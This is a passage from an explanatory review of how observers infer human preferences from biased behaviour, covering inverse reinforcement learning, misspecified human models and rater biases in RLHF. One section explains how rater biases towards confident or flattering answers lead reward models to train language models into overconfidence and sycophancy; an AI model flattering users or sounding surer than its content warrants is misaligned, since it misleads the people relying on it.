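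The researchers calculated the best routes using a reward of −1 for each step, −100 for a hole and, on slippery ground, a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from a neighbouring square. On slippery ground, each step along an edge therefore carries an expected penalty of about 33, as much as 33 extra steps. If the ground is really stable and a robot learning from such feedback assumes that people know it, the robot can explain their detours only by a strong dislike of edges or a liking for long routes. Marklund and Van Roy's method would not help here, because it assumes that a clip shows what actually happened, but these people feared an accident along the way.

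Shaheen and colleagues did not run a reward-learning algorithm on the feedback, so their trial shows what causes the error but not how large it is. They cite Gong and Zhang (2020), in which ignoring false beliefs led to inferred preferences opposite to the true ones. In practice, people could learn by watching the robot, but a cautious person who always stops it before the edge will never see it cross safely.

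### Looking only a few steps ahead

Someone with accurate beliefs can still plan badly by not thinking far enough ahead. If a person considers only h steps, the Bellman equation becomes

V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V_(h−1)(s′) ]

with V_0 = 0, so nothing beyond the last step counts. For the smoker who wants to quit (1 for smoking, −2 for abstaining, 4 for each free day, γ = 0.8), the number of days he considers, including today, decides what he does.

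| Days considered | Value of smoking today | Value of abstaining today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.90 |

If he looks four days ahead or less, he smokes every day, and an observer who assumes that he plans properly will again conclude that a free day is worth at most 2.5 to him. But he has no present bias and doesn't intend to quit tomorrow. A doctor who described the fifth day to him would change his mind, but this wouldn't work on a man with a low γ, who already knows what that day would be like and doesn't care enough about it.

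People also limit their planning by considering only some of the options. If a woman reads only the first five pension plans on a list of a hundred, an observer that assumes she considered them all will wrongly conclude that she rejected the other 95, just as an observer might wrongly conclude that a man who has never heard of nicotine patches has rejected them.

An observer rarely knows how far someone has thought, so it has to average over the possibilities:

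P(a | s) = Σ P(n) · P_n(a | s)

Here n is a planning budget, such as the number of possible moves a person examines before acting, and P_n gives the behaviour of someone with that budget. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) applies this idea to people who plan as they go. The simulated person searches until her budget runs out, follows the best partial plan she has found, and then searches again. The observer keeps many guesses about her goal and her current plan, and extends or drops them as she acts.

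This lets the observer learn from failures. Suppose a key can be used only once, and a player opens the nearest door with it, then finds that she needed it for the door in front of the gem she wanted. A perfect planner would do that only if she wanted something behind the first door. An observer that allows for limited planning can infer that she may well have wanted the gem but reached her planning limit before she noticed the second lock. In tests that included backtracking and failed plans, the method inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian versions of IRL.

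In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred the budget itself along with people's goals. They applied the method to routes through mazes, how people phrase descriptions for one another, and human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as noisy rationality, and in chess the inferred budgets rose with the players' skill.

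Chess shows why a budget and a low β are different things. A player who looks three moves ahead will walk into a trap that closes on the fourth move every time she meets it, and she will reliably avoid one that closes on the second. With any positive β, noisy rationality makes the losing move less likely than the sound one in both positions. A budget can represent both, but it also costs the observer far more computation, since it has to simulate the person's search. And because everyone at a chessboard is trying to win, these games test the inference of budgets and not of goals. (Some researchers argue that stopping early is itself rational, given what thinking costs.)

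### People who are still learning

IRL normally treats a person's way of choosing as fixed, but a film fan may not know that she loves thrillers until she has tried some. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. After 181 attempts at the task, an observer that wrongly assumed the learner's way of choosing was fixed and noisy still gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. The earliest attempts misled the observer most, which is a good reason to let people practise before collecting their demonstrations.

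An observer that does allow for learning can sometimes infer more from a beginner than from an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. A beginner who presses the first button, gets a banana and presses the same button again has probably shown that she likes bananas. In Giles and Chan's grid experiments, which used no human data, learners were more informative than fixed choosers when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less informative when choices were reliable (β = 10). The observer usually did much better with a roughly correct model of how the person learned than with no model.

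Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that what an observer can be sure of learning from a learner depends on how she makes mistakes. They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward she loses by not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best one, but it can't count on learning anything else. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or she may like every genre equally. Her record would be the same either way, so the observer wouldn't know what to suggest if the thrillers ran out.

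Abdel Sadek and colleagues can guarantee more for a learner who keeps making noisy choices while her estimates of her own rewards improve. If the observer knows β, it can infer the differences in reward from how often she picks each option, as it would from raters' comparisons. If 70% of her choices over a long period are thrillers and 20% are comedies, the estimated reward for thrillers is ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 higher than for comedies at β = 1. Her early experiments distort these shares, but they matter less as the record grows, and the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weakest for options she rarely picks. They also conjecture that decisions based on such estimates would be close to the best.

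Neither guarantee covers the smoker, though. Both assume that people's mistakes fade with experience, and he has been making the same one for years.

### Losses, gains and distorted probabilities

The last assumption is that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people really choose between gambles, and revised it in 1992. In this theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain:

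v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses

The exponent α is below 1, so each further dollar matters a little less, and λ sets how much more losses count. People also replace each probability p with a weight,

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

where c is below 1. This raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. From the choices of 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 50% chance gets 42%.

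Suppose someone offers a woman with these values a coin toss in which she wins 150 dollars or loses 100. On average the toss would earn her 25 dollars. Her own valuation is

0.421 × 150^0.88 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 34.6 − 58.8 = −24.2

so she refuses. A risk-neutral observer takes her reward to be some number m times the money she expects to receive. By the noisy-rationality formula she is more likely to accept than to refuse whenever m is positive. If she refuses such offers nine times out of ten, the best-fitting m is therefore negative, and the observer concludes that she would rather have less money.

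A less literal observer might infer that she dislikes gambling so much that avoiding a bet is worth at least 25 dollars to her. That wouldn't explain why she pays a dollar for a ticket with a 1% chance of an 80-dollar prize, which loses her 20 cents on average. Prospect theory predicts that she will refuse the coin toss but still buy the ticket, because she gives the small chance of winning more than five times its real weight.

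Economists have traditionally explained refusals like hers by supposing that extra money matters less to people the richer they are, but this explanation has absurd consequences for small bets. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if it were true of someone who would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, however much money she had, she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large.

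### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, let the observer infer a person's attitude to risk along with what she wants. Their person acts as if she were unsure of the probabilities and expected the worst of them:

value of a gamble = min over q in U of Σ q(x) · x

U is a set of probability distributions that includes the real one, and q(x) is the probability of outcome x under a distribution q in U. For a risk-neutral person, U contains only the real distribution. A larger U represents a more cautious person, and someone whose U contains every distribution considers only the worst case.

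The expected value of the coin toss is 150 · (1 − q) − 100 · q, where q is the probability of losing, and it is negative when q is above 0.6. She refused the toss, so her U includes a probability above 0.6. If she would accept a toss that wins 250 dollars or loses 100, no probability in her U exceeds 0.71. A few such choices narrow down her attitude to risk, and the observer no longer has to explain her caution by a dislike of money. In a simulated driving game, Majumdar and colleagues' method reproduced driving styles from very cautious to risk-neutral, and fitted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did.

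However, this model can't explain the lottery ticket. Because U includes the real probabilities, the model never assigns a gamble a value above its average payoff, as people often do when offered a small chance of a large prize. At about the same time, Ratliff and Mazumdar designed an IRL algorithm that can use value functions like those of prospect theory, which allow for both.

Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots the full prospect-theory model. In one example, people choose between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130. The gamble is worth 104 on average, but people tend to take the 100. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the certain 100 has a value of 57.5 and the gamble only 44.0, because the model underweights the 80% probability. With the real probability, the gamble would have a value of 58.0 and people would narrowly prefer it,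 so the bend in the value function is not enough to explain the choice. Loss aversion plays no part because neither option involves a loss.

Their experiments included one in which drivers decided whether to stop at a traffic light that might turn red, and another in which people and a robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower or a more efficient one that might fall. The risk-aware model predicted people's choices better than noisy rationality did, and robots that used it worked with people more safely and efficiently. But the researchers set the payoffs themselves, so the experiments tested how well the model predicted choices, not whether a robot could infer unknown wants from risky choices. Since 2024, developers have also built prospect theory into the training of language models, for a different purpose.

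### One detour, several explanations

These models can all explain the same behaviour, as can temptation and ordinary tastes. In the experiments of Evans and colleagues, someone who takes the long way to the vegetarian café may have thought the noodle shop was open, may be avoiding the donut shop, may not have planned far enough to consider the shorter route, or may like to walk.

These explanations predict different responses to a change, so the observer could test them by changing one thing at a time and seeing which way the walker goes next.

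| Why she took the long way | She learns that the noodle shop has closed | The donut shop shuts | Someone shows her the short way |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought the noodle shop was open | Short way | Long way | Long way |
| She was avoiding the donuts | Long way | Short way | Long way |
| She hadn't thought of the short way | Long way | Long way | Short way |
| She likes the walk | Long way | Long way | Long way |

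An observer that only watches has to wait for such changes to happen by chance. Even an observer that can make them gets no direct evidence that she likes walking, and can only infer it when none of the changes alters her route. If its model of humans leaves out one of the biases, it will not make the change that would reveal that bias, and will attribute her route to taste. People can also have more than one reason for what they do. If she is both avoiding the donuts and unaware of the short way, no single change will alter her route, and an observer that tried all three in turn would conclude that she enjoys the walk.

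## How large the error is when the model of the person is wrong

An observer that leaves a bias out of its human model will attribute the resulting behaviour to the person's preferences, and so infer the wrong reward function. If a roughly correct human model leads to a roughly correct reward function, developers can improve their models gradually and expect better results each time. But if a slight mistake can ruin the inference, they need a perfect model, which nobody has. Studies published between 2021 and 2024 seem to disagree about which is true.

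They do agree on what misspecification is. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it with two human models. The first, g, is the rule by which the person really turns a reward function into behaviour. The second, f, is the rule that the observer assumes. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own rule:

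f(R_h) = g(R*)

The human model is misspecified if f and g differ. R_h can then fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. For example, the naive smoker values a free day at 4, but an observer that assumes perfect choice infers a value of 2.5 or less.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between f and g and the distance between R_h and R* before they can say how large the error is. Their different choices explain much of the disagreement.

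### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the error with simulated people, because an experimenter can't give real volunteers a chosen bias and doesn't know their true reward functions. Asking volunteers what they want may not help, since biases can distort their answers too. To simulate biased people, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation and changed one part of it at a time.

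| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error | An average over all actions, weighted by exp(β · value), replaces the best value |
| Transitions | Illusion of control | Each probability p becomes proportional to pⁿ |
| Transitions | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability p becomes proportional to p · exp(ω · value of the outcome) |
| Reward | Loss aversion | A gain of r counts as ln(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c · ln(1 + r) |
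| Sum of reward and future value | Attention to peaks only | The larger of the current reward and a blend of it with the future value replaces the sum |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | γ is lower, planning stops after h steps, or a hyperbolic formula replaces γ |

Numbers such as n, ω, c, β and h set the strength of each bias. With n = 2, for example, a person treats an 80% chance as 94%. With ω = 3.16, a person facing two equally likely outcomes whose values differ by 1 treats the better one as 96% likely.

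The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states in each problem gave a reward when the person left them, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or the human model, not from approximation in the calculation.

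Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. The log loss is 0 for a perfect observer and ln 64, or about 4.16, for one that learns nothing and keeps the probability at 1/64.

### Worse than not watching

When the people were biased, an observer that assumed noisy rationality with β = 10 could have a higher log loss than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In the smoker example, an observer that starts with even odds on whether he wants to quit has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If it assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, then after ten cigarettes it puts the odds at 310,000 to one against the truth, that he wants to quit, and its log loss rises to 12.6.

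One example uses a small icy grid with holes, a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead never considers the top reward, so she heads for the bottom whatever the top is worth. An observer that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the random problems, using the wrong human model did far more harm than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another. The wrong model also did great harm in a driving simulation.

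The model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. For example, the woman who leaves her report until the fourth Saturday has true costs that rise from 3 to 13 and a b of 1/2, and the observer is comparing those costs with the same costs in reverse order.

| Observer's assumption | Odds in favour of the wrong costs after three delays |
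|---|---|
| No present bias | 23,000 to 1 |
| b = 0.75 | 73 to 1 |
| b = 0.5 (correct) | 2.6 to 1 |

Even the correct model gives slightly higher odds to the wrong answer here, because one report is little evidence. But assuming half the true strength of the bias removes most of the error, and a few other observations could easily outweigh odds of 73 to one.

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. It assumed a low γ when the person actually stopped planning after h steps, or the reverse. In both cases, it still made better inferences than an observer that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging because the observer seems to need only a rough idea of the direction of the bias, which a psychologist can often supply.

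### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

A biased person can be a better source of information than a rational one, as long as the observer knows the bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative. The "illusion of control" with n = 0.1 was second, although a person with that setting treats an 80% chance as 53% and so actually underestimates her control.

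Chan and colleagues chose the best strength of each bias for this comparison, which favours the biased people. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

Behaviour is informative when it changes with the reward function, but rational people with different wants often do the same thing. On the icy grid, a rational person next to a hole steps away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and moves towards the larger reward, so her move shows which one it is. Mutual information measures how informative behaviour is. It is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before it sees the policy minus its average uncertainty afterwards. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely. In one such problem, the first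 action is worth some positive amount and the second is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whatever its value, but how often a noisy person mistakenly takes the second reveals exactly how much the first is worth.

The driving test had a similar result. A simulated driver had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. The driver replanned constantly, looking 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew how many.

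| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Score of a car using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An observer that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver who looked 7 steps ahead revealed almost nothing, because she merged in much the same way whatever her weight on speed. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged normally. We would expect a log loss of about 0.69 if this behaviour split the four weights into two pairs, and 0.824 if it separated one weight from the other three.

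The last two columns come from a second inference method, which Chan and colleagues helped by starting it from the true weights. They show that a large error in the reward function can do little harm. At 7 steps the inferred reward was quite unlike the true one, yet a car that used it scored 0.856, on a scale where the best possible drive scores 1 and driving straight at constant speed scores 0. The reward inferred at 5 steps was less accurate than the one inferred at 3 steps but led to a better drive.

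Whether a bias helps also depends on which reward functions the observer is trying to tell apart. An unbiased smoker quits if a free day is worth more than 2.5 to him. A naive smoker with the same wants and a b of 0.7 tries to quit only if it is worth more than about 4.4. If the observer is choosing between values of 4 and 5, only the biased man's behaviour shows which is right, but if the values are 2 and 3, only the unbiased man's does. The bias moves the threshold for trying to quit, and Chan and colleagues found that in their problems biases often moved such thresholds to where they helped the observer tell reward functions apart.

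They suggest that robots might learn more if people deliberately acted short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but add that this would need testing on real people. The benefit also depends on knowing the bias precisely. With only rough knowledge of it, a robot may not learn more than it would from a rational person, even if it does better than it would by assuming the person is noisily rational.

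### Tiny errors in the model and huge errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relation between the error in the human model and the error in the inferred reward. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters, θ, and measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio between the real probability of the person's action and the probability the model gives it. The divergence is 0 if the model is right, and about 0.037 if the person takes one of two actions 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%.

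Their first theorem is discouraging, and it applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the demonstrations, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

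In a simple example, a person turns a dial to a setting between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether she prefers low or high settings. The observer sees her turn it to exactly 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people who prefer low settings also greatly overvalue a very small range of settings right at 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the divergence is tiny. The only observation happens to fall within that range, and the true θ is near 0.

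Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to coincide with the data. It also has to make each setting within the tiny range far more likely than almost identical settings just outside it.

Their second theorem rules out such quirks and gives a more hopeful result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

It requires the human model to be strongly log-concave, which means that the log of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. So once increasing a reward makes an action less likely, increasing it further can never make the action more likely.

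Imagining unlimited data helps show why the theorem holds. With the true reward function, the assumed model predicts the person worse than a perfect predictor would, by an amount equal to the divergence. The inferred reward function fits better but can't beat a perfect predictor, so its lead over the true one is at most the divergence. The inferred reward function is at the peak of the curve of fit, and because that curve bends at a rate of at least c, a true reward function only slightly below the peak can't be very far from the inferred one.

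The raters who choose a confident but wrong medical answer 75% of the time illustrate the theorem's guarantee. If, by their own standards, the correct answer is better by 1, and β = 1, noisy rationality predicts that they choose the wrong answer 27% of the time, and the divergence is 0.50. If the difference in reward can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, and the theorem limits the squared error to 9.5. The actual squared error is 4.4, because the model puts the wrong answer ahead by 1.1 instead of behind by 1. The theorem guarantees that the correct answer stays ahead only if the divergence is below about 0.05. Raters would then have to choose the wrong answer less than about 42% of the time, and a common bias can easily push the rate above that.

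### How tight the bound is for short-sighted people

For a person whose discount factor is lower than the observer assumes, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence itself:

divergence ≤ 2 · A · R_max · |γ_assumed − γ_true| / [(1 − γ_assumed) · (1 − γ_true)]

A is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, this gives

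2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 720

With these rewards, the values of two actions can differ by at most 200, so the divergence can never exceed about 201 whatever the person does. A limit of 720 therefore adds no information. We would still have to multiply it by 2/c to get a limit on the error in the reward function. The corresponding formula for false beliefs about transitions has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, and it gives a limit of 8,000 when γ is 0.99 and the person's beliefs about where an action leads are off by a total of 0.1.

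The error can be small even when the limit on it is loose, so the experiments matter more here. In three simulated grids, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past pools of lava to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people had too low a γ, and others underestimated how often they would slip. In both cases the error in the inferred value rose smoothly with the divergence, and less than proportionally. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was from the play of simulated people who misjudged the effect of the thrusters or were still learning the game. The error rose in the same way.

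Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all 10 players and treated it as the true human policy. They then changed the observer's model in steps from near-perfect play towards that policy, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model improved.

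This is the best evidence in these studies that better human models help when people's errors are real, but the test was easy. The sequence of models ended at the correct one, so the inference error had to shrink by the end, and the experiment could show only that it didn't fluctuate sharply along the way. A developer improving a model by guesswork won't move straight towards the correct one. The observer also had only one number to infer, and an imitation of ten people combined may behave more smoothly than any one of them.

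### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how a person's real behaviour can differ from the assumed model and still lead to an acceptable inferred reward function, whatever the person's true reward function is. They define "acceptable" in two ways. The weaker standard requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable and an assistant has to choose among the rest.

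| Assumed human model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Tolerates no misspecification | Tolerates no misspecification |
| Noisy rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some cases, with no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

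Maximum causal entropy is a model related to noisy rationality in which the person also values keeping her choices random. It can describe someone who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection would ruin the faster trip.

The first entry for noisy rationality, the field's default assumption, shows that the observer can learn the right best policy even from people who don't follow the exponential formula. Someone who makes errors nine times as often when tired, or one time in ten whatever the stakes, will still lead the observer to that policy if the best action remains her most common one in every state. This condition is also necessary, and the smoker fails it. Under the stronger standard, almost any departure from the formula matters. The raters who catch spelling mistakes more reliably than dangerous doses meet the weaker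 standard but not the stronger one.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions, even under the weaker standard, except in trivial cases. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose the factor more or less arbitrarily.

A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a woman with a γ of 0.99 can receive 990 units of reward today and give back 1,000 tomorrow. The loan is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 to her, so with β = 1 she takes it half the time. An observer that assumes a γ of 0.98 values the loan at 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 and expects her to take it almost always. Because she takes it only half the time, the observer concludes that she dislikes borrowing by an amount worth 10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. For a loan ten times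 as large, the error would be 100.

The proofs rely on adding rewards of this kind, which cancel out at only one discount factor. Researchers call this potential shaping. Similarly, a fair bet cancels out only if the transition probabilities are right. An even chance of winning or losing 1,000 has an expected value of zero, but an observer that puts the chance of winning at 51% values it at 20.

The 2023 results require exactly the same best policies, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor γ would lead to nearly correct conclusions. But in their long 2024 article, they report that even mild errors in γ or the transitions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

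For this they needed a measure of distance, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use to define robustness. A human model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ under consideration. In words, whatever the person wants, the observer will end up within ε of it. The definition also requires f and g to differ, f to be able to produce every policy that g can, and the observer to stay within ε when its model is correct.

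The distance d is one of the STARC metrics. To calculate it, we remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as loans that break even at the true γ. We then rescale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. d is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

### Why the results seem to conflict

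| Work | Error in the human model | Error in the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Wrong type or strength of bias | Log loss over a short list of candidates |
| Hong and colleagues | Divergence between real and predicted behaviour | Squared distance between parameters |
| Skalse and Abate | Any difference between f and g, including a slightly wrong γ | Difference in how the two rank policies |

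The same mistake can be small by one of these measures and large by another. In the loan example, γ is off by only 0.01, but the observer expects the woman to borrow more than 99.99% of the time when she actually borrows 50% of the time. The divergence is 4.3, a large error by Hong and colleagues' standard. So a small error in γ can make the inference badly wrong, even if small errors in the predictions can't.

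The measures of reward error can disagree just as sharply. If someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and the observer infers that she prefers coffee by 0.01, the squared distance is tiny, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. If the observer instead infers that she prefers tea by 100, the squared distance is enormous, but the STARC distance is 0. Skalse and Abate argue that a useful measure should be small only when it would be safe to act on the inferred reward function. By that test STARC is better, although it gives the maximum error for a reversed preference between two nearly equal drinks. Hong and colleagues defend measuring the parameters directly, arguing that designers often don't know where they will use a reward function and that some environments can magnify any disagreement.

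The results also differ in which reward functions they consider. Skalse and Abate's guarantees must hold for every reward function in the set, including one with gigantic loans. Chan and colleagues allowed only four values for each of three rewards, which ruled out such extremes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results might disappear if the observer knew more about what people can want. For example, a wrong γ does no harm if only one transition has a reward.

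Two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions are harder to defend. The first is that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. The second is log-concavity. They leave open how often it holds, and they give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that a developer who trusts the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

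The bound also depends on the divergence at the true reward function, which no developer can observe. Developers can see only how well the model predicts behaviour at the inferred reward function. For the medical raters, the divergence is 0.50 at the true reward function and 0 at the inferred one. The theorem gives developers a good reason to improve their human models, but they can't use it to work out how much more improvement is needed.

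### Short-sightedness and procrastination

The "myopic" people simulated by Chan and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues don't procrastinate in the economists' sense of dropping a plan because its costs have become immediate. Both papers model myopia as a lower discount factor γ, which makes a person impatient but doesn't cause her to drop plans for this reason. Chan and colleagues also simulate a person who plans only a few steps ahead. She may change her plans, but only because she can now see a further step.

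Even their hyperbolic person keeps to her preferences. Chan and colleagues took a formula from earlier work that fits into the Bellman equation, and under it a payment of x after d steps is worth

V = x / (1 + d · k · x)

so that 1/V = 1/x + k · d. Each extra step of delay adds k to 1/V for every payment, so it can't change which of two payments is worth more. With k = 1, she prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, and she also prefers 100 in 30 days to 110 in 31. The standard hyperbolic formula reverses the second preference. The findings about informative biases and rough models therefore may not carry over to people who resolve to quit each morning and smoke each evening.

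Robotics researchers use "myopic" differently again. In B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, the "myopic" teacher judges a clip of a robot mainly by its last moments. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this teacher and four other kinds of imperfect feedback, including accidental mistakes and skipped questions. But *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses "myopic" for a labeller who gives the end of a clip less weight, and "amnesic" for one who gives it more.

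### Simulated feedback in recent tests

Hussonnois and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, run and flip by having a labeller name what each short clip showed. The myopic and amnesic labellers worsened the results by about the same amount, perhaps because the clips were only 25 steps long. The harm was slight when 10% of the labels were wrong. The skills were much worse when more than half were wrong, but further training on the correct reward improved them.

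That pattern suggests a large margin for error only if errors are spread evenly. Suppose one comparison in ten involves a fast movement, and raters always judge these wrongly and the others correctly. The overall error rate is 10%, but raters misjudge every comparison that could reveal the value of speed. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on what they are comparing, such as how similar two clips are, and uses them to test a leading error-filtering method designed for uniform noise.

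For language models, Horter and colleagues found that it helps to know where the bias is. In their tests with simulated biased labels, using a bias detector to adjust β for each question gave 67.6% correct answers on the larger set of questions and 49.2% on the smaller one. Giving each question a random β did about as badly as using a fixed β.

Simulated people are convenient because the experimenter knows what they want, but they may not behave like real ones. Hussonnois and colleagues checked their simulated labeller by labelling 400 clips from a simple navigation task themselves. Their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time. Some of this was chance, but a more important reason was that the simulated labeller rejected paths that ended just outside the target area, which people tended to accept. The robot learned similar skills from both sets of labels. In this case the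 simulated labeller's reward function was a poor model of what people wanted, and the researchers found the mismatch only because they had labelled clips by hand.

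## Biased judgements in the training of language models

Present bias matters less in RLHF than it does for the smoker, because a rater who compares two answers about nicotine patches isn't trying to resist a cigarette. But she has to judge text she didn't write, often quickly, and such judgements have other biases.

Horter and colleagues cite a puzzle that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the feminist bank teller. This is a conjunction error, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who makes this error will mark down a correct answer to the puzzle. Another bias is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. A doctor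 who has seen "asthma" on a patient's chart may discount later signs of heart failure, and could do the same when rating medical answers.

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists other biases towards long answers, certain formatting, good openings, and answers that flatter or agree with the user (sycophancy). Few developers would think to warn raters about sycophancy, but biases towards length and formatting are easier to detect and correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people's judgements also change with the order in which they see the items.

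A reward model learns whatever features of an answer predict the raters' choices. If raters choose confident answers more often than the content justifies, confidence raises the score, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model sound confident on questions no rater has seen. As the medical example showed, no fixed β can reverse an error that most raters share.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research. Developers select the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good, and filter out or merge their disagreements. Current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how it defines the population and whether it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) had already urged AI researchers to learn from survey methodology.

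### How firmly raters hold their choices

RLHF usually treats a choice as a noisy measurement of a preference that the rater already has. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants, who chose the better of two AI answers and then explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

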